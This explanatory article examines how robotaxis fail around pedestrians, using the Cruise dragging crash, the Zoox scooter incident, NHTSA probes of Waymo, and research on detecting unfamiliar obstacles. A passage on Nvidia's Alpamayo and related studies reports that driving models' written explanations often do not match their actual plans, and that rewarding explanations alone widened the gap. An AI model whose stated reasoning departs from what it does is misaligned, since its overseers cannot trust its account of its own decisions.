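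NHTSA's investigation (PE26001) covers an estimated 3,067 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system. Much like Koopman, the agency is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It is also examining how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it obeys posted speed limits, and what it does after an impact.

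NHTSA asked Waymo for video from the 30 seconds before the crash, matched to the car's acceleration, its planned path and its predictions for other road users. This should show whether the car was speeding up as it passed the queue of stopped cars, and whether its planner had allowed for anyone coming out from between them. NHTSA also asked how the system recognises school zones, children and groups of children. The spaces for the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

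Neither inquiry has produced a published finding. The NTSB's preliminary report, released on 3 March, does not give a probable cause. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story from 9 November, mentions NHTSA's investigation but reports no outcome.

That story is mainly about a related problem, Waymo's cars driving past stopped school buses. A stopped school bus with flashing red lights is about the clearest warning a driver can get that a hidden child may step out, and US drivers generally have to stop for one. In Austin, Texas, the school district documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing such buses. One car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at drop-off and pick-up times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law.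 The Star reported that the company refused.

Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 for a software fix that it said it had already installed by mid-November. NHTSA has opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after mid-November.

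## People on the ground beside the car: Cruise in 2023 and Zoox in 2025

The girl in Santa Monica got up and walked to the kerb, but someone who stays on the ground after a crash is in further danger because the car may drive off while they are beside or underneath it. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged an injured woman 20 feet (6 metres). In the same city in May 2025, a robotaxi run by Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, started moving while a scooter rider was lying next to it, though it didn't touch the rider again.

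### How a car loses someone at its side

A car's own body blocks its sensors' view of the ground nearby. Take a lidar 2 metres above the ground in the middle of the roof, with the edge of the roof 1.5 metres high and 0.7 metres to the side. The steepest pulse that clears the edge drops 0.5 metres for every 0.7 metres it travels sideways, so it reaches the ground

2.0 × 0.7/0.5 = 2.8 metres

from the middle of the car. The door is 0.9 metres from the middle, which leaves a strip of ground 1.9 metres wide that this lidar can't see. It can still see the head and chest of someone standing right next to the door. But one metre out from the door, the pulse is 64 centimetres above the ground, and it passes well over a person lying down.

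Extra cameras and short-range lidars mounted lower on the car can cover much of this strip, but they may also have gaps, and they detect little or nothing under the car.

Even when part of the person is in view, the detector may not recognise it. Detectors learn mostly from upright people, but someone on the ground looks low and wide, or only their legs are visible, sticking out from behind a wheel. Software that removes ground points may also remove part of an arm or a leg.

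The tracker can then make things worse by dropping an object it hasn't recently matched to a new detection. This is sensible for a cyclist who has turned a corner, but a person who disappears from view because they have fallen too close to the car is almost certainly still there. If the tracker drops objects after half a second, even someone walking away at 1.4 metres per second would have gone only 70 centimetres by then, and an injured person may not have moved at all.

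### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing 5th Street at Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were coming towards her side by side after their light had turned green. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

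Cruise (2024) released a two-part report on the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the first part, about the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical appendix based on the car's logs and video. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced the two parts together into one timeline. These are the main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

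| Seconds | The woman | The Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | On the pavement | Starts tracking her as a pedestrian |
| −7.9 | Enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph, accelerating |
| −5.3 | Leaves the car's lane | 13.5 mph, accelerating |
| −4.7 | Stops in the next lane | About 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | Lands in the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead | 18.4 mph |
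| −0.3 | On the ground | Labels her a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | On the ground | 19.1 mph; sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Under the car | Comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | Under the car | Sets off again |
| 8.8 | Partly under the rear of the car | Stops for good, 20 feet further on |

#### What the software made of her before the impact

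The ADS tracked the woman correctly for 35 seconds, until the Nissan hit her. It also correctly predicted that she would clear its lane before the car arrived, so it kept accelerating. Koopman argues that this may have broken California law, which requires a driver approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep that person safe.

When she landed, the car was 6.6 metres from the point where it hit her. If it had held its speed at 13.5 mph after she left its lane instead of accelerating, it would have been about 13 metres away and could have stopped in about 7 metres, even with the half-second it actually took to respond.

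While the pedestrian stood in the next lane, she was apparently waving to the oncoming traffic and didn't look towards the Nissan. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car's software predicted paths for the two of them that were consistent with a collision. But its planner checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's own path, not whether they might hit each other. Exponent lists this failure to anticipate the collision as a contributing factor.

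The ADS began to lose track of her within a second of the Nissan hitting her, as she went over its bonnet and onto its roof. By the time the ADS braked, it was responding to an unidentified object in its lane. It treated any such object as a possible vulnerable road user, which was a good rule, but it braked too late to reduce the impact speed by more than half a mile per hour.

#### Whether the car could have stopped

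Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had sent the command to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, as she landed in its lane. Responding instantly to her landing would be hard even for a computer. But that moment came 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her, which is ample time to respond to a crash in the next lane. It is therefore hard to see why the appendix also concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

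Exponent is also a little too lenient on human drivers. It says that drivers typically need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and concludes that a reasonable driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. But by Exponent's own deadline for braking, a driver who started to brake 2 seconds after the Nissan hit her would just have stopped in time. Most drivers would have been slower, and some wouldn't have noticed the first crash at all, so the conclusion holds for most drivers but not the quickest.

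Cruise paid for the report and redacted much of the appendix. Koopman recommends assuming that both present the company as favorably as possible. The timeline is still good evidence, since it comes from recorded data and much of it is unflattering to Cruise, but the judgements about what was avoidable are less trustworthy.

### Why the car drove on with her underneath

After a crash, a Cruise car either made an emergency stop and stayed put or pulled over to the edge of the road to get out of traffic. The software's response depended on what the car had hit, how serious the impact seemed and which side of the car was struck.

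To work out which side the impact was on, the software used the object's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the car's lidars could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The track therefore placed her beside the car, although she was in front of it. The software classified the impact as a side collision, a less serious category, and directed the car to pull over.

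The software was wrong about where she was. Its label for her made no difference at this stage because, when choosing a response, it treated everything other than a vehicle or large object as a vulnerable road user. It would have made the same choice if it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout.

A second error then set the car moving. The Cruise car was already in the lane nearest the kerb, which met the requirement for pulling over, and should have stayed there. But its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software searched for a better place to stop. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed still, but only because it was already in the kerb lane, and people might not have noticed the side-collision error until a later crash.

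After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car pulled forward at up to 7.7 mph with the woman trapped underneath. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left-hand camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected them, but it neither classified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's motion enough to make a wheel spin. About four seconds after the car set off, the ADS detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, treated this as a mechanical fault, and stopped the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

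Exponent concludes that an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking. This comparison is much firmer than the one about avoiding the impact, because it doesn't depend on fractions of a second.

In meetings with regulators the next day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but didn't tell them that the car had dragged her. It showed journalists a clip that ended before its car hit her. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging, though Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead.

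The woman survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

#### The recall

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems and describes a defect that could make a car pull over when it should stay put after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in its path. Cruise updated the software that detects collisions and chooses the response, and says that with the update the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise doesn't explain in the filing how the new software decides, so it is unclear whether it would also have responded correctly to a person in a different position.

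After reviewing past driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles in total. At the higher rate, the chance of at least one such collision in five million miles is

1 − e^(−5/10) ≈ 39%,

and at the lower rate it is about 5%. One event can't settle the rate, but it fits the pessimistic end of Cruise's range better. Even the optimistic end is frequent enough to matter for a large fleet, which would have two such collisions in 200 million miles.

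### The scooter rider beside a Zoox

On the evening of 8 May 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi was slowing for a right turn in San Francisco as someone on an electric scooter came along the kerb lane in the same direction. The car braked to a stop. The rider hit its right rear side and fell to the ground next to it. The car then started moving again, completed its turn and stopped a short distance down the next street. This account comes from Zoox's crash report, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces. The rider had a chipped tooth and jaw pain, declined medical attention and rode away.

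The injuries came from the fall, and the car made no further contact with the rider. But it had turned towards the side where the rider fell.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a defect that could in rare cases let a car set off "without continuing to detect" a person lying at certain places right beside it. This could happen when the car was stopped, about to set off, or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second (1.1 mph). The wording implies that the software may have detected the person at first and then stopped detecting them.

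The stated cause is that at such speeds the car "may not detect the presence" of a person lying in those places, which mostly repeats the description of the defect. Zoox doesn't say whether the person was outside the sensors' view, whether the detector failed to recognise a body on the ground, or whether the tracker wrongly dropped the person.

In the report, Zoox gives two reasons why faster cars were not affected. It says that a moving car is very unlikely to lose track of someone, and that if a collision put the person on the ground beside the car, a separate system detects the impact and alerts Zoox's remote staff. The first reason makes sense because a moving car has usually seen that ground from further back, before its own body blocked the view. The second suggests that a stationary car lacked the same protection, which would explain why the car wasn't kept in place after the scooter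 hit it, but Zoox doesn't confirm this.

The recall covered 270 vehicles, including driverless robotaxis and test cars with a driver. Zoox stopped all its driverless cars after the collision, confirmed the cause within a week, and resumed service after installing new software on 21 May. The recall report says only that the update addresses the problem. According to Carrier Management (2025), the update improves how the cars track people nearby and stops them from moving when someone is close. Zoox tested the update in simulation and on its vehicles but published no results, so outsiders can't tell how reliably it works.

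### A wrong belief and a lost track

Cruise's car detected that it had hit something but misidentified the location of the impact. Zoox's car had probably detected the rider, since it stopped as the rider reached the intersection, but it then set off as if nobody was there. Tracking also failed in the Cruise crash, and the failure caused harm by supplying a false position for the car's decision about what kind of crash had occurred.

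Neither fix therefore replaces the other. Software that always keeps the car stopped after a frontal collision wouldn't have helped the scooter rider, who ran into the side of a stopped car. It also wouldn't help someone who trips and falls beside a waiting robotaxi, because there is no collision to classify. Better tracking of people near the car would help in both of those cases, but it might not have protected the woman under the Cruise car, where the lidars had almost nothing to track.

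Both cars set off without knowing where the person was. A missing detection can mean that the space is empty or that the sensors can't see it, and software that treats both cases the same way will sometimes drive at a person it has just lost track of. Uber's software made a related mistake in Tempe when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's tracking history, but she was still in plain view of the lidar.

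### Remembering people until the space is clear

The general remedy is for the car to keep a record that someone was there until it has good evidence that they have gone. How long this takes depends on how well the sensors cover the spot.

If the software assigns a 95% probability to someone lying beside the car, the odds that a person is there are 19 to 1. If the sensors check the spot ten times a second, and each check has probability p of detecting a person who is there, every check that finds nobody multiplies those odds by 1 − p.

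- If the sensors see the spot well and p is 0.9, three empty checks bring the odds down to 0.019 to 1, or about 2%.
- If they see it poorly and p is 0.2, the same certainty takes 31 checks, or about three seconds.
- If the spot is in a blind zone, p is 0 and the odds stay at 19 to 1 however long the car waits.

A tracker that drops every unmatched object after a fixed number of frames ignores these differences. (The real waits would be longer, because misses in consecutive frames are not independent.)

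The car can also check whether a blind zone is empty by watching its edges. Someone who gets up and walks away has to cross ground the sensors cover, so if nobody has come out, the person is probably still there.

Neither method works well for the space under the car. Koopman argues that a robotaxi shouldn't move after a collision until it knows where every vulnerable road user is, "including potentially under the AV", and that it should wait briefly for remote staff. In the Cruise crash, staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. Waiting about ten seconds would have given the staff a chance to keep it still.

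Remote staff can make mistakes. The same team initially described the crash as a "minor collision". A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that anyone at Cruise did. Still, a person who has just watched the car hit a pedestrian is in a better position to decide what the car should do next than software that has lost track of her.

#### The price in stranded cars

A car that waits until it is certain blocks the road, and San Francisco officials had already criticised Cruise for cars that stopped in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that moved out of the way as fast as possible. He has no direct evidence for this, but it would explain why the car waited only a twentieth of a second.

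A rough calculation shows how long robotaxis would block lanes to prevent one collision. Suppose a robotaxi loses sight of someone within a metre of it once every 50 miles, and can confirm within a few seconds that the space is clear 99% of the time. Over 10 million miles, it would have to stay put and call for help 2,000 times. If it blocked a lane for two minutes each time, the total would be about 67 hours. Cruise estimated that its defect would have caused one collision every 10 million to 100 million miles, so preventing one would mean blocking a lane for between 67 and 670 hours.

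These figures are invented, except for Cruise's estimate. Delays of this size, spread over thousands of drivers, seem acceptable if they prevent an injury like the woman's. That judgment could change if some of the blocked vehicles were ambulances, or if the software often kept tracking people who had never been there.

A less disruptive rule would keep the car stopped only after it had touched something, which happens far less often. That rule would have kept the Cruise car still, but it would have worked for the Zoox only if the car had detected the scooter's impact.

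Staying still can also be dangerous. On 17 November 2026, a driverless Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego and reversed through a lowered barrier as a train approached, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. A rule that forbade all movement until every nearby space was clear could have left the car on the tracks. On an ordinary city street, though, a stationary car with its hazard lights on is much less dangerous than one moving over a trapped person.

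### Similar cases since

Three robotaxi recalls from 2026 concern problems other than people on the ground beside the car. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers heavy smoke at emergency scenes, and Vehicle Safety Recalls' *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) describes a Waymo recall of 3,871 vehicles. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) followed an investigation into behaviour such as changing lanes without yielding.

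Crashes that leave a person under or against a robotaxi have continued. Yicai's *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* reports that a robotaxi operated by the Chinese bike-sharing firm Hellobike hit two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, on 6 December 2025, trapping one underneath. A video described in Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) shows residents and police trying to lift the car off the victim. The authorities had not released an accident report when Yicai published its article, and neither article says whether the car kept moving after the impact, so the crash can't be compared with Cruise's in any detail.

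A crash in Dallas in August 2026 began much more like the one in San Francisco. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that an empty Waymo was travelling at about 24 mph when it detected a man 46 metres ahead who had stepped into the road on the far side. It slowed down in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV coming the other way hit him at about 35 mph and threw him about 9 metres into the Waymo's lane. The Waymo had slowed to about 5 mph when he struck its left rear side, and it stopped at once. The man died in hospital.

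Police said nobody was at fault, and FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports, citing police, that both vehicles stopped. The Waymo's speeds and detection distance come from the company. If they are right, its planner slowed for someone who was still in another lane, which Cruise's had not done. At 5 mph, a car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs less than half a metre to stop once its brakes act, compared with almost 5 metres at Cruise's 18.4 mph. The crash provides less evidence about whether the Waymo could perceive a man lying beside it, because a car that stays put after any contact doesn't need to perceive him.

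## Detecting obstacles the system has no name for

Cruise's rule is to treat any unidentified object in the car's lane as a possible person. This works only if the software detects the object, and a detector that looks for a fixed list of types may miss anything not on the list.

### Forced into a type or left out

A typical classifier computes a raw score z for each type on its list and turns the scores into probabilities:

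pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose the types are vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and background, and a person in a bulky inflatable costume gets raw scores of 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, which convert to probabilities of 34%, 28%, 15% and 23%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the software has to treat her as one of the four. It labels her a vehicle if the cut-off is 30%, but discards the detection if the cut-off is 35%.

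The softmax formula, which converts a detector's raw scores into probabilities, also removes information about how unfamiliar an object is. Subtracting 5 from every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an object that weakly resembles every known type gets the same result as one that strongly resembles them all. Some detectors score each type separately instead, but a strange object may then score low on every type and go undetected.

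Adding an "unknown" type helps only partly. The network learns it from whatever odd objects its makers happened to label, and the rest of the software still needs a sensible rule for such objects. (In Tempe, Uber's software assumed that anything labelled "other" would stay put.)

### Tracking filled space

The software can also skip the naming step. *Weakly and Self-Supervised Class-Agnostic Motion Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes methods that divide the area around the car into a grid seen from above and estimate motion for every region, whatever is in it. *CorrelationFlow* (2026) does this with lidar and no training at all:

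1. It flattens successive lidar sweeps into overhead images in which each cell is either filled or empty.
2. It groups connected filled cells into clusters.
3. It slides each cluster's earlier footprint across the later image and finds the shift that gives the best match.
4. It divides that shift by the time between sweeps and gives the resulting velocity to every point in the cluster.

For example, a cluster might cover 60 cells, each 10 centimetres wide, with sweeps a tenth of a second apart. If the software shifts the footprint four cells towards the road, 51 of the 60 cells match in the next sweep, compared with 57 for a shift of five cells and 52 for a shift of six. Five is the best fit, so the cluster moved half a metre in a tenth of a second, a speed of 5 metres per second. Rounding to whole cells could make this wrong by 0.5 metres per second, but measuring over half a second reduces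 the possible error to 0.1.

If the cluster is 12 metres from the car's lane and heading straight for it at 5 metres per second, it will arrive in 2.4 seconds. A car travelling at 25 mph that would reach the same spot at the same moment is 27 metres away. It needs 20 metres to stop, so the software can keep measuring for another 0.6 seconds before the car has to brake. The software can do this without identifying the cluster as a skateboarder or a runaway shopping trolley.

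*CorrelationFlow* came second in the unsupervised track of a 2026 motion-estimation challenge whose test data came from five datasets. *UniFlow* (2025) trains existing networks on several datasets together. It beat earlier work by 5.1% on Waymo's data and 35.2% on nuScenes, and also worked on motorway trucks and a type of lidar it hadn't trained on. Detectors that name objects often get worse when developers mix datasets, so motion seems to carry over to new settings better than names do. *SelfOccFlow* (Timoneda, Herb and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate together which parts of space are filled and how they move. It uses no human labels, so the training doesn't depend on anyone having labelled objects such as wheelchairs.

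None of this guarantees a good estimate for a particular person. If someone walks close enough to a parked car, their clusters may merge, and the best match for the merged cluster will be the car's, which hasn't moved. A grid also can't distinguish a drifting plastic bag from something worth braking for.

### Flagging the unfamiliar

Open-set detection estimates how much an input differs from the training data. The simplest score is one minus the highest class probability. The network's highest class probability for the person in the costume is 0.34, so she scores 0.66. An ordinary car that the network labels with 97% confidence scores 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the software flags her but not the car.

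A network can assign high confidence to a wrong label. If it labels a wheelchair user "vehicle" with 90% confidence, her uncertainty score is only 0.1. To flag her, the developers would have to set the threshold below 0.1, and the software would then also flag every shadow, puddle and distant car that the network labeled with 90% confidence or less.

Current methods use better scores and compute one for every pixel. Researchers often show the result as a heat map, as in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), where red marks the most unfamiliar areas. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) compares methods on RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images of road scenes with unexpected objects. These are some of the results:

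| Method | Average precision (out of 100) | Ordinary pixels flagged when the method catches 95% of unfamiliar ones |
|---|---|---|
| OodDINO | 95.2 | 2.1% |
| RbA | 90.3 | 4.9% |
| Mask2Anomaly | 79.7 | 13.5% |
| InternImage-L | 50.0 | 61.6% |

Even at the best rate, 2.1%, wrongly flagged pixels can outnumber correctly flagged ones when an unfamiliar object is small. If the object fills 1% of a two-million-pixel image, OodDINO would correctly flag 19,000 pixels and wrongly flag about 42,000. A car can use a stricter threshold, because detecting an object doesn't require flagging 95% of its pixels.

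A detector for unfamiliar obstacles can also ignore anything that isn't on the road. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) takes this approach and gets strong results on two benchmarks of obstacles on the road surface. It does worse on RoadAnomaly, which includes unfamiliar things on pavements and in vegetation. Ignoring everything off the road may be acceptable when the aim is to detect lost cargo, but it also means ignoring a person on the pavement who is about to step off the kerb.

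These benchmarks also barely test for unusual people. RoadAnomaly counts an object as unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the 19 classes in Cityscapes, a dataset of street images. Those classes include "person" and "rider". A wheelchair user is a person, so a method could get a perfect score without ever flagging a wheelchair user as unfamiliar.

### Describing the scene in words

A model trained on a wide range of images and text, not just driving data, may be able to tell whether a moving cluster is a horse, a mobility scooter or two people carrying a mattress. Several developers have therefore built driving models on top of vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. Some of these driving models generate a short explanation, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", before planning a path.

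#### Waymo's rare scenes

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 clips of rare situations from Waymo's cars. To check how rare these situations were, they ran their filters on 6.4 million miles of driving. The filters selected 0.1% of it, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or 0.03% of the total. The clips fall into 11 categories, including pedestrians who behave unexpectedly, cyclists who lose control, and objects such as animals and furniture on the road.

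For each test scene, experts rated three possible paths from 0 to 10. A model gets the rating of a path if its own plan stays within a set distance of it. Beyond that distance, the score falls to

rating × 0.1^(e − 1),

where e is the model's deviation divided by the allowed distance. A plan that strays 20% too far from a path rated 10 scores 6.3. The lowest possible score is 4, even for a plan that drives straight into someone.

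The best model, Poutine, which writes out its reasoning, scored 7.99. Two others that do so scored 7.74 and 7.56, while UniPlan, which doesn't, scored 7.78. The models also differed in training data and method, so the results don't show that writing out its reasoning helped Poutine. Xu and colleagues discuss only overall scores, which could hide that a model does well on construction sites but badly around pedestrians.

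#### Nvidia's Alpamayo

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) tests the effect of reasoning more directly by comparing a model that explains its decisions with a similar one that only plans paths. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six planned paths was off by 0.87 metres on average with reasoning and 0.99 metres without, a 12% improvement. In 75 simulated scenes, the reasoning model left the road in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the other model. It came too close to another road user in 3%, compared with 4%, a difference well within the margin of error. The simulated pedestrians only replayed recorded movements, so they could not react to the car.

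Nvidia also found that better explanations don't necessarily mean better driving. When Nvidia rewarded the model in training only for good reasoning, the grade for its explanations rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the planned path fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for matching the path raised that share to 85%.

The newest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters and takes input from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA reports a path error of 0.911 metres on 1,434 difficult samples, compared with 0.916 for a smaller predecessor. In 913 simulated scenes, it scored 1.50 against 1.37, again with overlapping margins of error. By the earlier paper's definition, a score of 1.50 means an average of 1.5 kilometres between incidents, though these scenes were meant to be hard. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*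 suggests using the model to train smaller ones that fit in a car, and adds simulated road users that can react.

### A pedestrian two seconds ahead

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) inserted an ordinary hazard, a computer-generated pedestrian or stationary car, into real driving scenes at a point the test car would reach within two seconds. Only the object and its shadow were added, so any difference between the system's plans for the two versions came from the inserted object.

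A standard detector found the objects in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The car should also have been able to stop easily when an object was two seconds ahead. At 25 mph that is about 22 metres, and a car braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 8 metres.

The table gives the increase in safe plans, in percentage points, when each model could see an object two seconds ahead. These are the results on NAVSIM, a public driving dataset:

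| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The Alpamayo models were at a disadvantage on NAVSIM because its camera images differ from those they trained on. On Nvidia's own data, Alpamayo 1.5 gained 36 points for standing pedestrians, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe.

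In most scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the Alpamayo models' explanations mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but the planned path usually didn't slow enough. Of the five ways an ADS can go wrong about a person, this is closest to going too fast, except that the explanation had already called for slowing down.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, found the same mismatch in a thousand rare scenes, such as road closures, accidents and bad weather. They extracted the steering and speed changes from each model's explanation and compared them with its path. Depending on the model, the steering, the speed or both didn't match in 50% to 97% of scenes. For eight of the ten models, all except the two Alpamayo models, following the explanation would usually have given better driving. When Alpamayo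 2's explanation and path didn't match, the path was better 62% of the time, and hiding the explanation from the part that plans the path made almost no difference to the model's score.

Alpamayo's explanations were right about inserted pedestrians but often worse than its paths elsewhere. These results are compatible, because a model trained to imitate mostly uneventful driving may steer well around roadworks but have few examples of emergency braking to learn from. Training on ordinary driving may even weaken the response. Theodoridis and colleagues tested ReCogDrive at three stages of training and found that its score for normal driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while its gain for stationary cars at low speeds fell from 10.4 points to 3.3.

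The researchers then trained ReCogDrive to brake. They made 11,742 training scenes with an object in the car's path and another 11,742 with the same objects beside the path, so that the model would learn not to brake for everything. They retrained only the part that produces the path. Averaged over all the objects and distances, the gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 points to 41.4, and the score for normal driving barely changed. The gain also rose for animals, from 0.1 points to 28.1, even though the new training scenes didn't include any.

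This is the best evidence here that a driving model can learn to avoid things it has no training examples of. It also suggests that ReCogDrive already detected the obstacles and only failed to respond to them. But the test scored single plans rather than continuous driving, so it doesn't show whether a model that reacts weakly at first would brake harder a moment later.

#### Objects, closures and a few people

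Very little of this work concerns unusual people. The pedestrians in ReactBench-AD, for example, stand or walk. *BLUE* (2026) reports results on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated scenes with rare cases such as animals crossing and fully blocked roads. The BLUE model completed 59% of the scenes, compared with 55% for the model it builds on. A planner given the simulator's true information about the scene completed 95%, so most of the scenes could be completed with accurate perception.

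*nuReasoning* (2026) has 20,000 clips of rare situations, but roadworks make up a large share. On its ten-point difficulty scale, 81% of the clips score only 5 or 6. Difficult encounters with vulnerable road users belong in the next band up, which holds 18% of the clips.

*SENSE-VAD* (2026) comes closest to covering distracted or unusual road users. It tests whether a vision-language model overlooks "social anomalies" that are in plain view. The model has to list the important objects, predict what each person will do, choose an action for the car and point out any danger. This could distinguish a failure to see someone from a failure to understand what they are doing. However, as the Alpamayo results show, a correct answer in words doesn't mean the car would brake.

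*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found that vision-language models small enough to run on little computing power sometimes missed a pedestrian within 20 metres. None of these driving models has a published score yet for handling a skateboarder or someone rolling backwards in a wheelchair.

### The price of caution: Zoox's braking recall

All these methods give a car more reasons to brake, and unnecessary braking can also hurt people. In April 2024, motorcycles hit two Zoox test cars from behind after the cars braked unexpectedly. Both cars were driving themselves with a safety driver on board.

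Zoox describes both crashes in a filing with NHTSA. In Las Vegas on 24 April, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was speeding up, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco four days later, a motorcycle riding between lanes came up quickly behind the car and moved across from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, which contributed to the motorcycle hitting the car.

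Zoox filed a recall of 258 vehicles in March 2025, after updating their software. According to Claims Journal (2025), one of the two faults could occur when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk and the car's light had just turned green. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions in all. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox's preliminary view was that neither fault was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was minor. It also told NHTSA that neither had recurred since 28 April 2024.

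Zoox describes the road users in the two crashes as a cyclist and a motorcyclist, so neither crash involved an unnamed object. It reports overcaution as the fault in one case and a wrong prediction in the other. But a car that brakes just as hard for every unfamiliar cluster would risk this kind of crash much more often.

How hard it brakes makes a large difference to whoever is behind. Suppose a motorcyclist is following at the same 25 mph and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both vehicles brake at 7 metres per second squared, the motorcyclist needs a gap of

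11.2 × 1.5 ≈ 17 metres.

If the car slows at only 2 metres per second squared, a gap of just over 3 metres is enough. One second of this braking slows the car to about 20 mph and cuts its stopping distance from 20 metres to 15. A planner can therefore brake gently when the evidence of danger is weak and brake hard only when it is strong. This wouldn't work for someone who appears a few metres ahead, because the car can't wait for better evidence.

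### What a name is still good for

A car can avoid an unnamed obstacle by staying clear of where it is and where its current motion will take it. That would have been enough to avoid hitting Elaine Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, but not someone who is about to change direction or start moving.

If a stationary cluster 2 metres from the car's path is a bin, the car can safely pass it at 25 mph. If it could be a person about to walk into the road, the earlier formula for hidden pedestrians limits the car to about 18 mph. A car that doesn't classify objects must either slow down for every bin or risk hitting a person who steps out.

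An open-set flag can let the planner avoid relying on a label and allow for more possible paths, but it doesn't identify the right one. A language-based model might recognise a woman pushing her wheelchair backwards with her feet and predict that she will keep moving backwards, but researchers would have to test that, and the car would have to use the prediction to control its braking.

A system that correctly recognises the type of road user can still mispredict what they will do. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) for its next recall, decided on that April, concerns software that was too confident about where another vehicle would go.

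## What crash records show about people outside the car

Investigations and staged tests show how a car can fail around one person, but not how often driverless cars hit people. The main U.S. data on that come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, which requires named companies (106 in 2026) to report crashes that involve automated driving.

### What companies have to report

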